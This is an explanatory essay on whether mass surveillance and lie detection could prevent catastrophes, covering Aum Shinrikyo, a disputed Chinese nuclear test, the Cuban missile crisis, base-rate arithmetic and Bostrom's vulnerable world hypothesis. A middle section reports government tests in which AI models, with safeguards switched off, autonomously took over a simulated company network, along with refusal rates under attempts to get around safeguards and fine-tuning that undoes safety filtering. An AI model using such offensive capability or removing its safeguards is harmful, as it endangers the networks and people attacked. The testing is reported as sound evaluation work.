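# Surveillance and lie detection as protection against catastrophe

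## Two dangers and two kinds of detection

Surveillance is the systematic watching of what people do in order to protect or control them, roughly as defined in the entry *Surveillance* on the EA Forum, a discussion site about doing good effectively. Lie detection is the attempt to infer from a person's body, brain, behaviour or words whether they believe what they say. Police forces and intelligence agencies have long used both. Since the early 2000s, a few philosophers and researchers who study global catastrophes have discussed using them to prevent such catastrophes. Better surveillance might stop a small group from killing millions of people, and better lie detection might let governments that fear each other believe each other's promises and so avoid an arms race or a war. Critics answer that the same tools would give enormous power to whoever ran them.

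### A small group with a pathogen

On June 29, 1993, five residents of Kameido, in eastern Tokyo, complained to the local health authorities about a foul smell. Officials traced it to the eight-storey headquarters of Aum Shinrikyo, a religious group whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached a coming apocalypse. They asked to see inside, but members refused. On July 1 neighbours noticed mist rising from a cooling tower on the roof, and officials received 118 complaints that day. They collected some of the oily fluid running down the wall and put it in a refrigerator. The next morning Asahara agreed to vacate the building, and most people forgot about the incident.

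The mist contained *Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax. Members later testified that they had hoped to start an epidemic that would set off a world war and leave Asahara ruling the world. The public learned this only in May 1996, more than a year after the group had attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin. In *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*, Takahashi, Keim and colleagues (2004) reconstructed the episode from the one surviving tube of fluid, which the local authorities agreed to release for testing in November 1999. They telephoned 39 medical facilities serving the neighbourhood and found no sign of a human case. The group had grown a harmless vaccine strain, the liquid was far too dilute, and the sprayer kept breaking down.

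A rogue actor is a person or small group willing to cause mass destruction against the wishes of nearly everyone. Aum is the best-documented example. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on its weapons, but only about a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks. In 1990 they drove trucks around Tokyo, spraying what they believed was botulinum toxin near the parliament, the Imperial Palace and other places, and the authorities did not notice.

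Bleek finds the case both reassuring and worrying. Biological weapons turned out to be much harder to make than popular accounts suggest, even for a rich group with some scientific training. But much of the failure came from bungling, which a later group might avoid, and Aum kept trying after each failure. I read the case as evidence that a dozen people may want to try to destroy a civilization, though not that they can. It also shows that officials can have a smell, a mist, a refused inspection and a physical sample in front of them without working out what is going on.

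One detail counts in favour of policing, which is that fear of detection interrupted Aum's weapons programme for a while even though nobody had detected it. In the autumn of 1990 police arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the group was building chemical weapons plants on the land. A key member recalled that the group expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It took up biological weapons again in 1992.

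Detection still depends partly on luck. In September 2026 police in East Cleveland, Ohio, answered a call about gunshots and ended up in a standoff with a man. He then told an officer that he was making ricin, a poison from castor beans, in his refrigerator. News 5 Cleveland's *New details uncovered in deadly biological weapon case* reported that the material tested positive, and prosecutors have charged him. He was on federal supervised release after a conviction for trying to blow up a bridge, but the officers at the door had never heard of him.

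### Two states that do not believe each other

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test on June 22, 2020. He added that China had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons of TNT. China's Foreign Ministry called the claims "outright lies" and accused the United States of inventing an excuse to restart its own tests, according to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026).

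Neutral experts could not settle the matter. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions. Its head, Robert Floyd, said that the network had detected nothing on that date that looked like a nuclear test. But *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reported that he also said the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT and above. DiNanno alleged that China had used "decoupling", setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity so that much of the shock never reaches the surrounding rock. The sensors registered two faint tremors twelve seconds apart, according to Dnes.bg's *Наистина ли Китай тества ядрени оръжия?*, a Bulgarian news article, but the tremors were too weak for the organization to identify their cause.

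China had a little over 200 warheads in 2019, and US intelligence expects it to deploy 1,000 by 2030. Ankit Panda, a nuclear weapons expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told NPR that China had not explained the build-up and that American "imaginations have run wild". The build-up is a large part of why the United States let New START, its last arms control treaty with Russia, lapse the day before DiNanno spoke. President Trump wants to resume US nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, fears that each test would give another country a reason to carry out a bigger one.

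Each government says it has kept to its testing moratorium or is only responding to the other side, and neither can convince the other. Distrust may not be the only problem, though. If China wants a larger arsenal for reasons Washington would dislike, a truthful explanation would not reassure Washington even if Washington believed it.

### Acts, beliefs and compliance

Surveillance observes acts, such as purchases, meetings or a release from a cooling tower. Mass surveillance covers a whole population without prior suspicion of the individuals in it, while targeted monitoring covers particular materials, equipment, laboratories or services. Either can be used for preventive policing, which means stopping an illegal act before someone carries it out. But somebody still has to interpret the acts observed, as Kameido shows.

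In lie detection, an examiner tries to find out whether a person believes a statement. An inspector doing verification uses evidence to check whether a party is keeping an agreement, whatever that party says. Surveillance and verification overlap in practice, since a satellite photograph from surveillance can also be evidence in verification. The difference between a belief and a fact is clearer, as a case from the Cold War shows.

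In early September 1962 Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, assured Robert Kennedy, the US attorney general and the president's brother, that the Soviet Union had not put long-range missiles in Cuba and would not do so. American reconnaissance then found the missile sites. On the evening of October 23 Kennedy went to the Soviet embassy and accused Moscow of deceit. According to Kennedy's (1962) record of the conversation, *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy*, Dobrynin replied that as far as he knew there were still no missiles in Cuba.

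Dobrynin seems to have meant it. In his report to Moscow, *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to the USSR MFA* (1962), he wrote that Kennedy had remarked that even the ambassador, who had his government's full trust, did not know about the missiles. He later charged in his memoir, according to Publishers Weekly's review, *In Confidence*, that Moscow had made him an unwilling instrument of its deceit. Such ignorance was common among Soviet diplomats. Secrecy in Moscow was so strict that they had to learn the terms for their own country's weapons from American negotiators, according to a document collection from the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington.

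If Kennedy had brought a perfect lie detector to the embassy, Dobrynin would have passed, but the missiles would still have been in Cuba. An inspector at the launch sites would have found the assurance false without questioning anyone. Conversely, an official who boasts of a secret weapon that does not exist would fail the lie test even though his country would pass the inspection.

The obvious remedy is to test someone higher up. Kennedy was sure that Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, knew about the missiles. But Dobrynin told Kennedy he did not believe Gromyko thought there were any, so one sincere official was vouching for another. A lie test also depends on how the question is worded. Soviet assurances described the weapons in Cuba as "defensive", and an official who knew everything might honestly have used that word for missiles that he saw as a shield against an American invasion.

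The findings of inspections can also be disputed. Dobrynin objected that the American pictures showed sites and not missiles. And inspectors can only examine what exists now. Satellite photographs of the new tunnels at China's test site cannot show what Chinese leaders intend to do with them. Plans exist in people's heads and perhaps in their papers, so a reliable lie detector would provide evidence of intentions that no inspector can.

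### How often an alarm is right

All of these methods make mistakes, and four terms describe how often:

- Sensitivity is the share of real cases (plotters, liars or violators) that a test flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the test wrongly flags.
- The base rate is the share of real cases in the group tested.
- The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged cases that are real.

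People often confuse sensitivity with PPV. A test that catches 90 per cent of liars sounds as if it must be right about 90 per cent of the people it flags, but the two numbers can be very far apart. The link between them is:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The top of the fraction is the real cases that the test flags. The bottom is everyone that it flags, innocent people included.

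Suppose that 2,000 customers leave a shop through an alarm gate in a day, and that 1 per cent of them, 20 people, are carrying something they have not paid for. The gate beeps for 90 per cent of the thieves and, because the cashier forgot to remove some tags, for 5 per cent of the honest customers. It therefore beeps for 18 thieves and 99 of the 1,980 honest customers. Since 18 of these 117 people are thieves, the PPV is about 15 per cent. The formula gives the same answer: 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495) ≈ 0.15.

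If the same gate stood at a back door where half the people going out were thieves, its PPV would rise to about 95 per cent. This matters because the two dangers have very different base rates. Hardly anyone in a whole population is planning mass murder. Among governments that already have a motive to cheat on a treaty, cheating may be fairly common.

The PPV covers only the cases where the alarm goes off. When it stays silent, the relevant measure is sensitivity. The test-ban network has a good record with large explosions and detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, but it can easily miss a small one in a cavity (a "decoupled" test). The absence of an alarm for June 22, 2020 is therefore strong evidence against a large test but weak evidence against a tiny one. The United States has been trying to close this gap. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel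 Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment with ordinary explosives that should help analysts recognize a decoupled test.

Analysts could also treat weaker signals as suspicious. That would raise sensitivity, but it would also raise the false positive rate, because mine blasts and small earthquakes shake the ground too. Most kinds of detection involve the same tradeoff, and the right threshold depends on whether a missed case or a false accusation does more harm.

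### Where the idea came from

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a short note by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the long-term future of world politics, discusses surveillance and lie detection together. It is based on informal remarks he published in 2002. Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Even a moral code could produce one, if everybody adopted it and people could monitor and enforce compliance well enough.

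Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. He listed "improved surveillance (including reliable lie detection)" among the technologies that might help bring one about, along with mind control, communication technologies and artificial intelligence. He expected cryptography to work against some kinds of singleton, particularly those that rely on strong central control.

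Bostrom argued that a singleton could solve problems that separate states cannot, and he listed dangerous arms races first. But his proposal already included the worry about tyranny, because with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket". When one country goes wrong today, others can overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or offer a better example. A bad singleton would have no other countries to do this, and Bostrom warned that surveillance might let it prevent internal challenges permanently.

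In that note, surveillance matters mainly because it might make a singleton possible. By 2019, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom was treating it as a defence against rogue actors. He considered inventions that would let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with readily available materials, and concluded that a general defence against them would need real-time surveillance of the whole world.

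Other writers were already looking for less drastic designs. The EA Forum's reading list includes Paul Christiano's "Surveil things, not people" from 2018 and a 2016 paper on lawful surveillance that preserves privacy. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, named surveillance in 2020 as a problem that might deserve far more research. It said that advanced surveillance might prove necessary to protect civilization, but that many people think it endangers political freedom.

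That disagreement is partly about facts. Is detection needed, given that Aum failed without anyone stopping it and that rival states have sometimes made peace without lie detection? Does it work against a plotter hidden among millions of innocent people, or against an official who has practised his answer? If it does work, how much privacy would people lose, and who could stop the watchers from abusing what they know?

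## The argument that rogue actors make surveillance necessary

Aum Shinrikyo failed largely because biological weapons are hard to make. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom considers what would happen if some future weapon were easy to make. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Every ball so far has been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (partly harmful), but there could also be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

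The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In its exact form it says that continued technological development will sooner or later give people capabilities with which the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely, unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is roughly the present world order, and Bostrom defines it by three features:

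- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems, particularly where states see vital security interests at stake.
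- Diverse motivations. People and states have the ordinary human range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population of about 8.3 billion is about 1.2 billion people, which as a share of humanity is more than double the toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom chose a threshold below extinction, at a level of harm that might persuade even people who distrust government surveillance to accept a lot more of it.

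Surveillance matters most for what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, where destruction becomes so easy that the "apocalyptic residual" (people who would destroy civilization even if it badly hurt them) makes devastation extremely likely. Devastation could also come from powerful states that gain by striking first, from millions of people each doing a little damage (as with greenhouse gases), or from an experiment that goes wrong. Watching citizens would help much less in those cases.

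### Easy nukes and bio-doom

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Luckily, a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines an "easy nukes" world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Devastating civilization would still take hundreds of bombs in hundreds of cities, which one person could not manage. But hundreds of people might each destroy one city, out of hatred, greed, delusion or a wish to see what would happen, and they would not need to coordinate.

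He then makes the weapon harder to build. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to produce a single bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, so this "moderately easy nukes" case might not count as a civilizational vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same team needs a year to produce a biological agent that can kill billions after one release, and he expects that civilization would probably not last more than a few years. So a technology can create a Type-1 vulnerability by making moderate harm extremely easy or by making extreme harm moderately easy.

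Real physics does not allow easy nukes, but a civilization could be vulnerable without suspecting it. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen gives an example that requires no change to the laws of nature. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium sand. Its inhabitants would hardly ever see a fire and would think a planet-wide one absurd, until they learned enough chemistry to start one. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows why a long run without disaster is weak evidence of safety. Chance produces very few of the possible arrangements of matter, while scientists who understand the chemistry can deliberately make the dangerous ones.

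### The argument step by step

Bostrom does not number his premises, but his case for surveillance comes down to these:

1. Technology will put the means of mass destruction within reach of many individuals or small groups.
2. Some of those people would use them, whatever it cost them.
3. Secrecy, control of materials and deterrence cannot always stop such people.
4. Only preventive policing of near-perfect reliability can stop them, and it requires watching everybody.
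5. A surveillance system takes years to build and the danger could appear within days, so the system must exist first.

A civilization that wants general protection against rogue actors must therefore build the capacity for mass surveillance in advance. Bostrom accepts that narrower measures can protect against particular weapons, and he suggests starting with them. His examples include tracking key materials and equipment, checking the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories, and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. But he thinks such measures would cover only some of the possible black balls.

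He also claims less than headlines about his work suggest. In April 2019, shortly after he presented the idea in a TED talk, Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, ran a story titled *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. He told the newspaper that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", and he acknowledged to the head of TED that both surveillance and global governance carried "massive risks". The paper leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He claims only that the hypothesis provides one considerable reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He says almost nothing about the downsides, which he regards as well known, and does not say whether the benefits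 outweigh them.

Still, he writes that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. Considering only the danger from rogue actors, he would also be satisfied if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

### Is destruction becoming easier?

Some of the best recent evidence on access to dangerous skills comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with strong defences and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 12 runs out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra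 and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026), which almost anyone who wanted to attack a network could afford.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The bigger limitation for Bostrom's argument is that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Taking over a company's computers also falls far short of killing a billion people. The result does show that a machine can now do work that used to require a skilled team.

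Whether rogue actors can use that machine depends on who controls it. The public version of Astra has safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in tests of attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, all but about one in twelve, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An open-weight model is harder to control because anyone can run the published files without asking the developer. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this does not predict how soon open models will match the latest jumps, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks they may reach comparable abilities in 2027.

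Evidence from biology is more directly relevant to bio-doom. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, summarizes two years of AISI's testing. AI systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously couldn't have done. The laboratory finding is more worrying, because Aum's failures were largely practical. However, these were controlled tests, and completing a laboratory task under supervision doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon.

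Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this filtering works well in open-weight protein models, but that people who download a model may be able to undo it by training the model further (fine-tuning).

All this is fairly strong evidence that AI is lowering the skill needed for some dangerous work, but not that a black ball exists. Bio-doom also requires an agent that a small team could make and that would kill billions after a single release. Tests of how well AI helps beginners cannot establish that such an agent is possible.

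### How many people would do it?

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no threat of punishment would deter. He gives no data for this. At one in a million, about 8,300 such people would be alive today.

The number of people willing to cause a catastrophe matters less than how many of them have the means. If a share *p* of people are willing and *n* people are able, the chance that at least one person is both is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a million and 10,000 people able to build the necessary weapon, that chance is about 1 per cent. With a million able people it is 63 per cent, and with ten million it is almost certain. So if the weapon becomes easier to build, the danger can rise greatly even if nobody's motives change.

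The formula assumes that willingness and ability are unrelated, and critics have good reason to doubt this. People who want destruction for its own sake are few, and they may also be isolated and not very competent. Terrorists with political aims are more numerous, but governments can sometimes negotiate with them, and killing a billion people would serve very few political aims. Aum does not fit neatly into either group. It was neither isolated nor short of money, and its leader wanted an apocalypse but also wanted to rule whatever was left. Bostrom adds that al-Qaeda also sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

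Sceptics can also point out that mass destruction has looked feasible for decades and that some people clearly want it, yet it has not happened. Perhaps it is harder than it looks, or the people who want it are incompetent, or the police and intelligence services are better than they seem. Aum's history supports the first two explanations, since its biological attacks failed even though the authorities did not notice them at the time. But neither explanation is very reassuring if AI can supply the missing competence. The third, if correct, is an argument for keeping existing surveillance and perhaps extending it.

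Bostrom estimates that if governments halved the apocalyptic residual instead of watching everyone, they would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many attackers a given black ball would require, so he treats each power of ten (one attacker, ten, a hundred and so on) as about equally likely. Halving the residual moves it by 0.3 of a power of ten. This lowers the risk by about 10 percentage points if the plausible range covers three powers of ten, and by about 5 if it covers six.

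In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, objects that totalitarianism creates many members of the residual, so the residual is not a fixed group of people. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. On this view, surveillance could start a vicious circle in which heavier policing drifts towards totalitarianism, radicalizes more people and so increases the danger it was supposed to reduce.

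The mechanism is believable, but Ćirković supports it with a novel and classic writing on totalitarian regimes rather than data on what surveillance does to the people under it. Bostrom's arithmetic also implies that if halving the residual removes only 5 or 10 percentage points of risk, doubling it adds no more than that. Surveillance would have to multiply the number of would-be destroyers many times over to cancel the benefit of an effective system. But if the system caught few plotters, even a small increase in their number could leave the world worse off.

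### Secrecy, controls and defence

In the late 1930s Szilard persuaded some physicists not to publish on fission, but others refused. Bostrom describes the dilemma of a scientist in that position, who can persuade few colleagues to stop without explaining why the work is dangerous, but spreads the dangerous idea by explaining it. Even a perfectly kept secret lasts only until another scientist makes the same discovery.

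Controlling materials works better when a weapon needs something scarce. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, thought a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to build for anyone who had the plutonium. The world has been fairly safe from home-made nuclear bombs because hardly anyone can get plutonium. Paul Christiano's proposal to watch things instead of people suits such weapons, but it would fail in the easy nukes world, where the ingredients are in every house. Members of the apocalyptic residual would, by definition, act even if they were certain to be caught, so deterrence fails against them.

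Governments could also try to leave the black ball in the urn. Bostrom rejects a halt to all technological development, because permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe, but he favours slowing dangerous lines of research and speeding up protective ones. Ćirković wants to go further and map technologies in advance so that researchers can avoid the dangerous ones. He compares this to a car mechanic, who can repair an engine without knowing every part because he understands how the parts work together. But the mechanic's understanding comes from experience with engines that nobody has with black balls. A good map would also help a rogue actor find dangerous technologies. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can add to the danger by producing hazardous information.

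Defence is the more serious alternative. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) observes that violence between people declined over the past four centuries, even though science gave individuals far more power to do harm. Better institutions, stronger norms and more cooperation increased what he calls the supply of safety. He uses the phrase "recipe for ruin" for a simple, cheap set of instructions that would let ordinary people do catastrophic damage, and he stresses that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on its surroundings. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do little harm to another that is already immune. Good enough vaccines and air filters could therefore turn a black ball grey.

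Nielsen does not think this will always work. He expects people to discover recipes for ruin eventually, and he thinks some may be "dominant", meaning extremely difficult to defend against, no matter what else people have built. His fanciful example is a cheap way of making a large black hole on the Earth's surface. The only protection would be to suppress the research that led to it. That would presumably require someone to monitor researchers, so even this alternative would involve some surveillance.

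Nielsen calls the rival to Bostrom's hypothesis the Friendly World Hypothesis. It is roughly the idea that people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are now. He sees the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum and suspects that which one people favour depends largely on their training. Physicists and chemists, unlike economists, have often seen simple rules produce astonishing effects. No experiment can settle the question safely, because the only decisive way to prove that a recipe for ruin exists would be to find one. But the case for watching everybody depends on the answer, since narrower measures will be enough if defences can keep up or if every serious weapon needs something scarce.

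### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what near-perfect preventive policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". The original Panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a guard could watch any inmate at any time. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. He chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the other ways people could use such a system.

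The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the AI sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. Encryption would not protect a plotter, since the cameras would record his screen.

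Bostrom includes some safeguards. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, and AI and human overseers watch the officers. In one variant, 100 randomly chosen citizens see an anonymized clip, and the authorities receive the original only if at least ten of the citizens think it deserves investigation. In another, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. He also suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before the system will operate and each official sees only what a decision requires. He thinks such a system might be feasible but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

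Surveillance would have to be almost perfectly reliable. In the easy nukes world with 8,300 people who would each destroy a city, a system that stopped 99 per cent of them would still let 83 cities be destroyed. To bring the expected number of attacks below one, it would have to stop about 99.99 per cent, and in the bio-doom case a single failure could be enough to cause the catastrophe. Such a system might also produce more false alarms than its officers could handle. Bostrom expects the public to tolerate many mistakes after a few cities had been destroyed, including the imprisonment of a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would be a positive predictive value of about 1 per cent.

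The surveillance must also be worldwide. If one person anywhere can start a pandemic that kills billions, a single country that refuses to watch its citizens leaves everyone exposed. Bostrom says other countries would treat it much like a failed state that shelters terrorists, even if it refused out of respect for a constitutional right to privacy. He therefore pairs preventive policing with a global authority strong enough to make every state take part, which makes the proposal much harder to achieve politically.

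Bostrom supposes that the system's cost might fall to about US$140 per person per year, which he puts at less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He does not derive the $140 or say how he measures GDP. For 8.3 billion people, the system would cost about $1.16 trillion a year. That is just under 1 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates, which is now roughly $120 trillion. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, world GDP is well over $200 trillion and the share is a little over half of 1 per cent. When he published in 2019, his claim was true only at purchasing power parity, because the share at market rates was about 1.2 per cent.

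Market rates are probably the better guide for cameras and computer chips, which countries buy at world prices, but freedom officers' wages would vary with local incomes. The cost as a share of income would also vary widely between countries. Where GDP is $1,000 per person, a $140 tag would take 14 per cent of national income, so rich countries would have to pay for much of a worldwide system.

Bostrom adds that at this price the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. But his argument from catastrophe supports only the power to stop acts that almost everybody opposes. The savings would come from using the tags against theft, assault and whatever else a government chose to forbid, which is the expansion that worries people who fear despotism.

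### Building it before the danger appears

Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball comes into view before building a surveillance system, because the warning could be too short. He imagines that a leading laboratory published a paper last week, and that today a blogger is explaining how anyone could use the result for mass destruction. The world might then have days or even hours to respond, while a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. He also doubts that governments would cooperate quickly even against an obvious threat. They all accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, but after decades of effort they had achieved only limited disarmament.

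Bostrom therefore considers building the system early and leaving most of it switched off. He concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could simply switch the rest on. But he argues that a careful project begun in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny if the alternative is a reckless one that frightened governments rush through after an attack. That is a reasonable point about crises, but it assumes that the safeguards would survive one, and a government frightened enough to rush through a new system could just as easily remove them.

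Some evidence suggests that warnings can be short. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on its first attempt. If specialists who test these models can be that wrong about the next few months, governments should not count on advance warning of a dangerous capability.

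However, a capability can arrive suddenly in one place and take time to reach everyone. In cyber skills, open-weight models have recently lagged closed ones by four to seven months, which is one measure of that delay. This is much longer than Bostrom's hours or days, though too short to build a Panopticon. He allows that the delay could be longer for biology. A new technique might at first need special equipment and training, so that for several years only the staff of certain laboratories could misuse it. Governments could screen those people closely while preparing other defences, without having to put a camera on anyone else.

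## Whether mass surveillance can find a rare plotter

Even if a government built a surveillance system in time, the system would still have to pick out the right people. Suppose that a country has 100 million adults and that 100 of them are plotting mass murder. That is one in a million, the figure Bostrom suggests for the apocalyptic residual, although presumably fewer people are plotting at any moment than would be willing to. Suppose also that the system flags 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else, which would be extraordinarily good for a test of human behaviour.

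The system flags 99 of the 100 plotters. It also flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, or about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 1,000 is a plotter. Bostrom expects a frightened public to accept a ratio of 100 innocent people to every plotter. To meet even that ratio, the system could flag no more than 9,900 innocent people, so its false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 with no loss of sensitivity. If the country had only one plotter, the rate would have to fall to 1 in a million.

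These rates also depend on how often the system makes a judgment. A system using a camera worn around the neck would assess each person at least once a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent a day, it would raise 36.5 million false alarms a year, and if they fell at random, about 31 per cent of innocent adults would set off at least one. In practice, the system would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as chemistry teachers and crime novelists, which would spare most others but be much worse for those flagged.

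The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. In the High-tech Panopticon, an officer first looks at the video. Bostrom also mentions a milder policy than prison, which is to stop people under weak suspicion from getting the equipment and materials they would need. But every alarm takes someone's time. If each of the 100,000 people took one investigator a day, the work would occupy about 450 investigators for a year.

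### When one miss is enough

With a sensitivity of 99 per cent, the system misses one plotter in 100 on average. If there are 100 plotters and it catches each one independently, the chance that it catches them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To raise that chance to 99 per cent, the sensitivity would have to be about 99.99 per cent, or one miss in 10,000.

This matters most with a weapon like the one in bio-doom, where stopping 99 plotters out of 100 might do little more than delay the catastrophe. The risk also builds up over time. If 100 new plotters appeared every year, a system with 99 per cent sensitivity would have about one chance in 23,000 of catching all 1,000 over ten years. With 99.99 per cent sensitivity, the chance would be about 90 per cent.

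The calculation assumes that the misses are independent, and they probably wouldn't be. At the opposite extreme, all 100 plotters use the same method, and the system either recognizes it or doesn't. With the same average sensitivity, there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody gets through and a 1 per cent chance that everybody does. This is much safer than independent misses if a single success is enough for disaster. If each success instead destroys one city, the expected loss is one city in both cases, but here it comes from a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 cities at once.

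Shared weaknesses also limit how safe the system can be. If there is a 5 per cent chance that plotters have discovered a trick that defeats it, the chance of stopping them all can't exceed 95 per cent, however well the system works otherwise. Measuring its sensitivity on past plotters would not reveal this weakness, because those plotters did not know the trick.

A government would need a system with both very few misses and very few false alarms, but reducing one normally increases the other. Such a system might give each person a suspicion score, with the scores of plotters and innocent people forming two bell curves of equal width. The centres of the curves would have to be 5.4 standard deviations apart for the system to flag 99 per cent of plotters but only 0.1 per cent of innocent people. For comparison, the average heights of men and women differ by about two standard deviations. To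 flag 99.99 per cent of plotters but only 0.01 per cent of innocent people, the system would need the centres to be 7.4 standard deviations apart.

### What reviews of real programmes found

Some of the best public evidence comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a US agency whose members can see classified files. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

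Intelligence agencies defended their surveillance with a list of 54 counterterrorism successes, 12 of which involved the phone records. For PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014), the board examined those 12 in depth. It asked what the records had contributed and whether investigators could have got similar results by more targeted means. It sorted the cases into overlapping categories:

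| What the phone records did | Cases out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Supplied leads quickly in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Arguably identified an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Directly contributed to discovering a plot | 0 |
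| Directly contributed to disrupting a plot | 0 |

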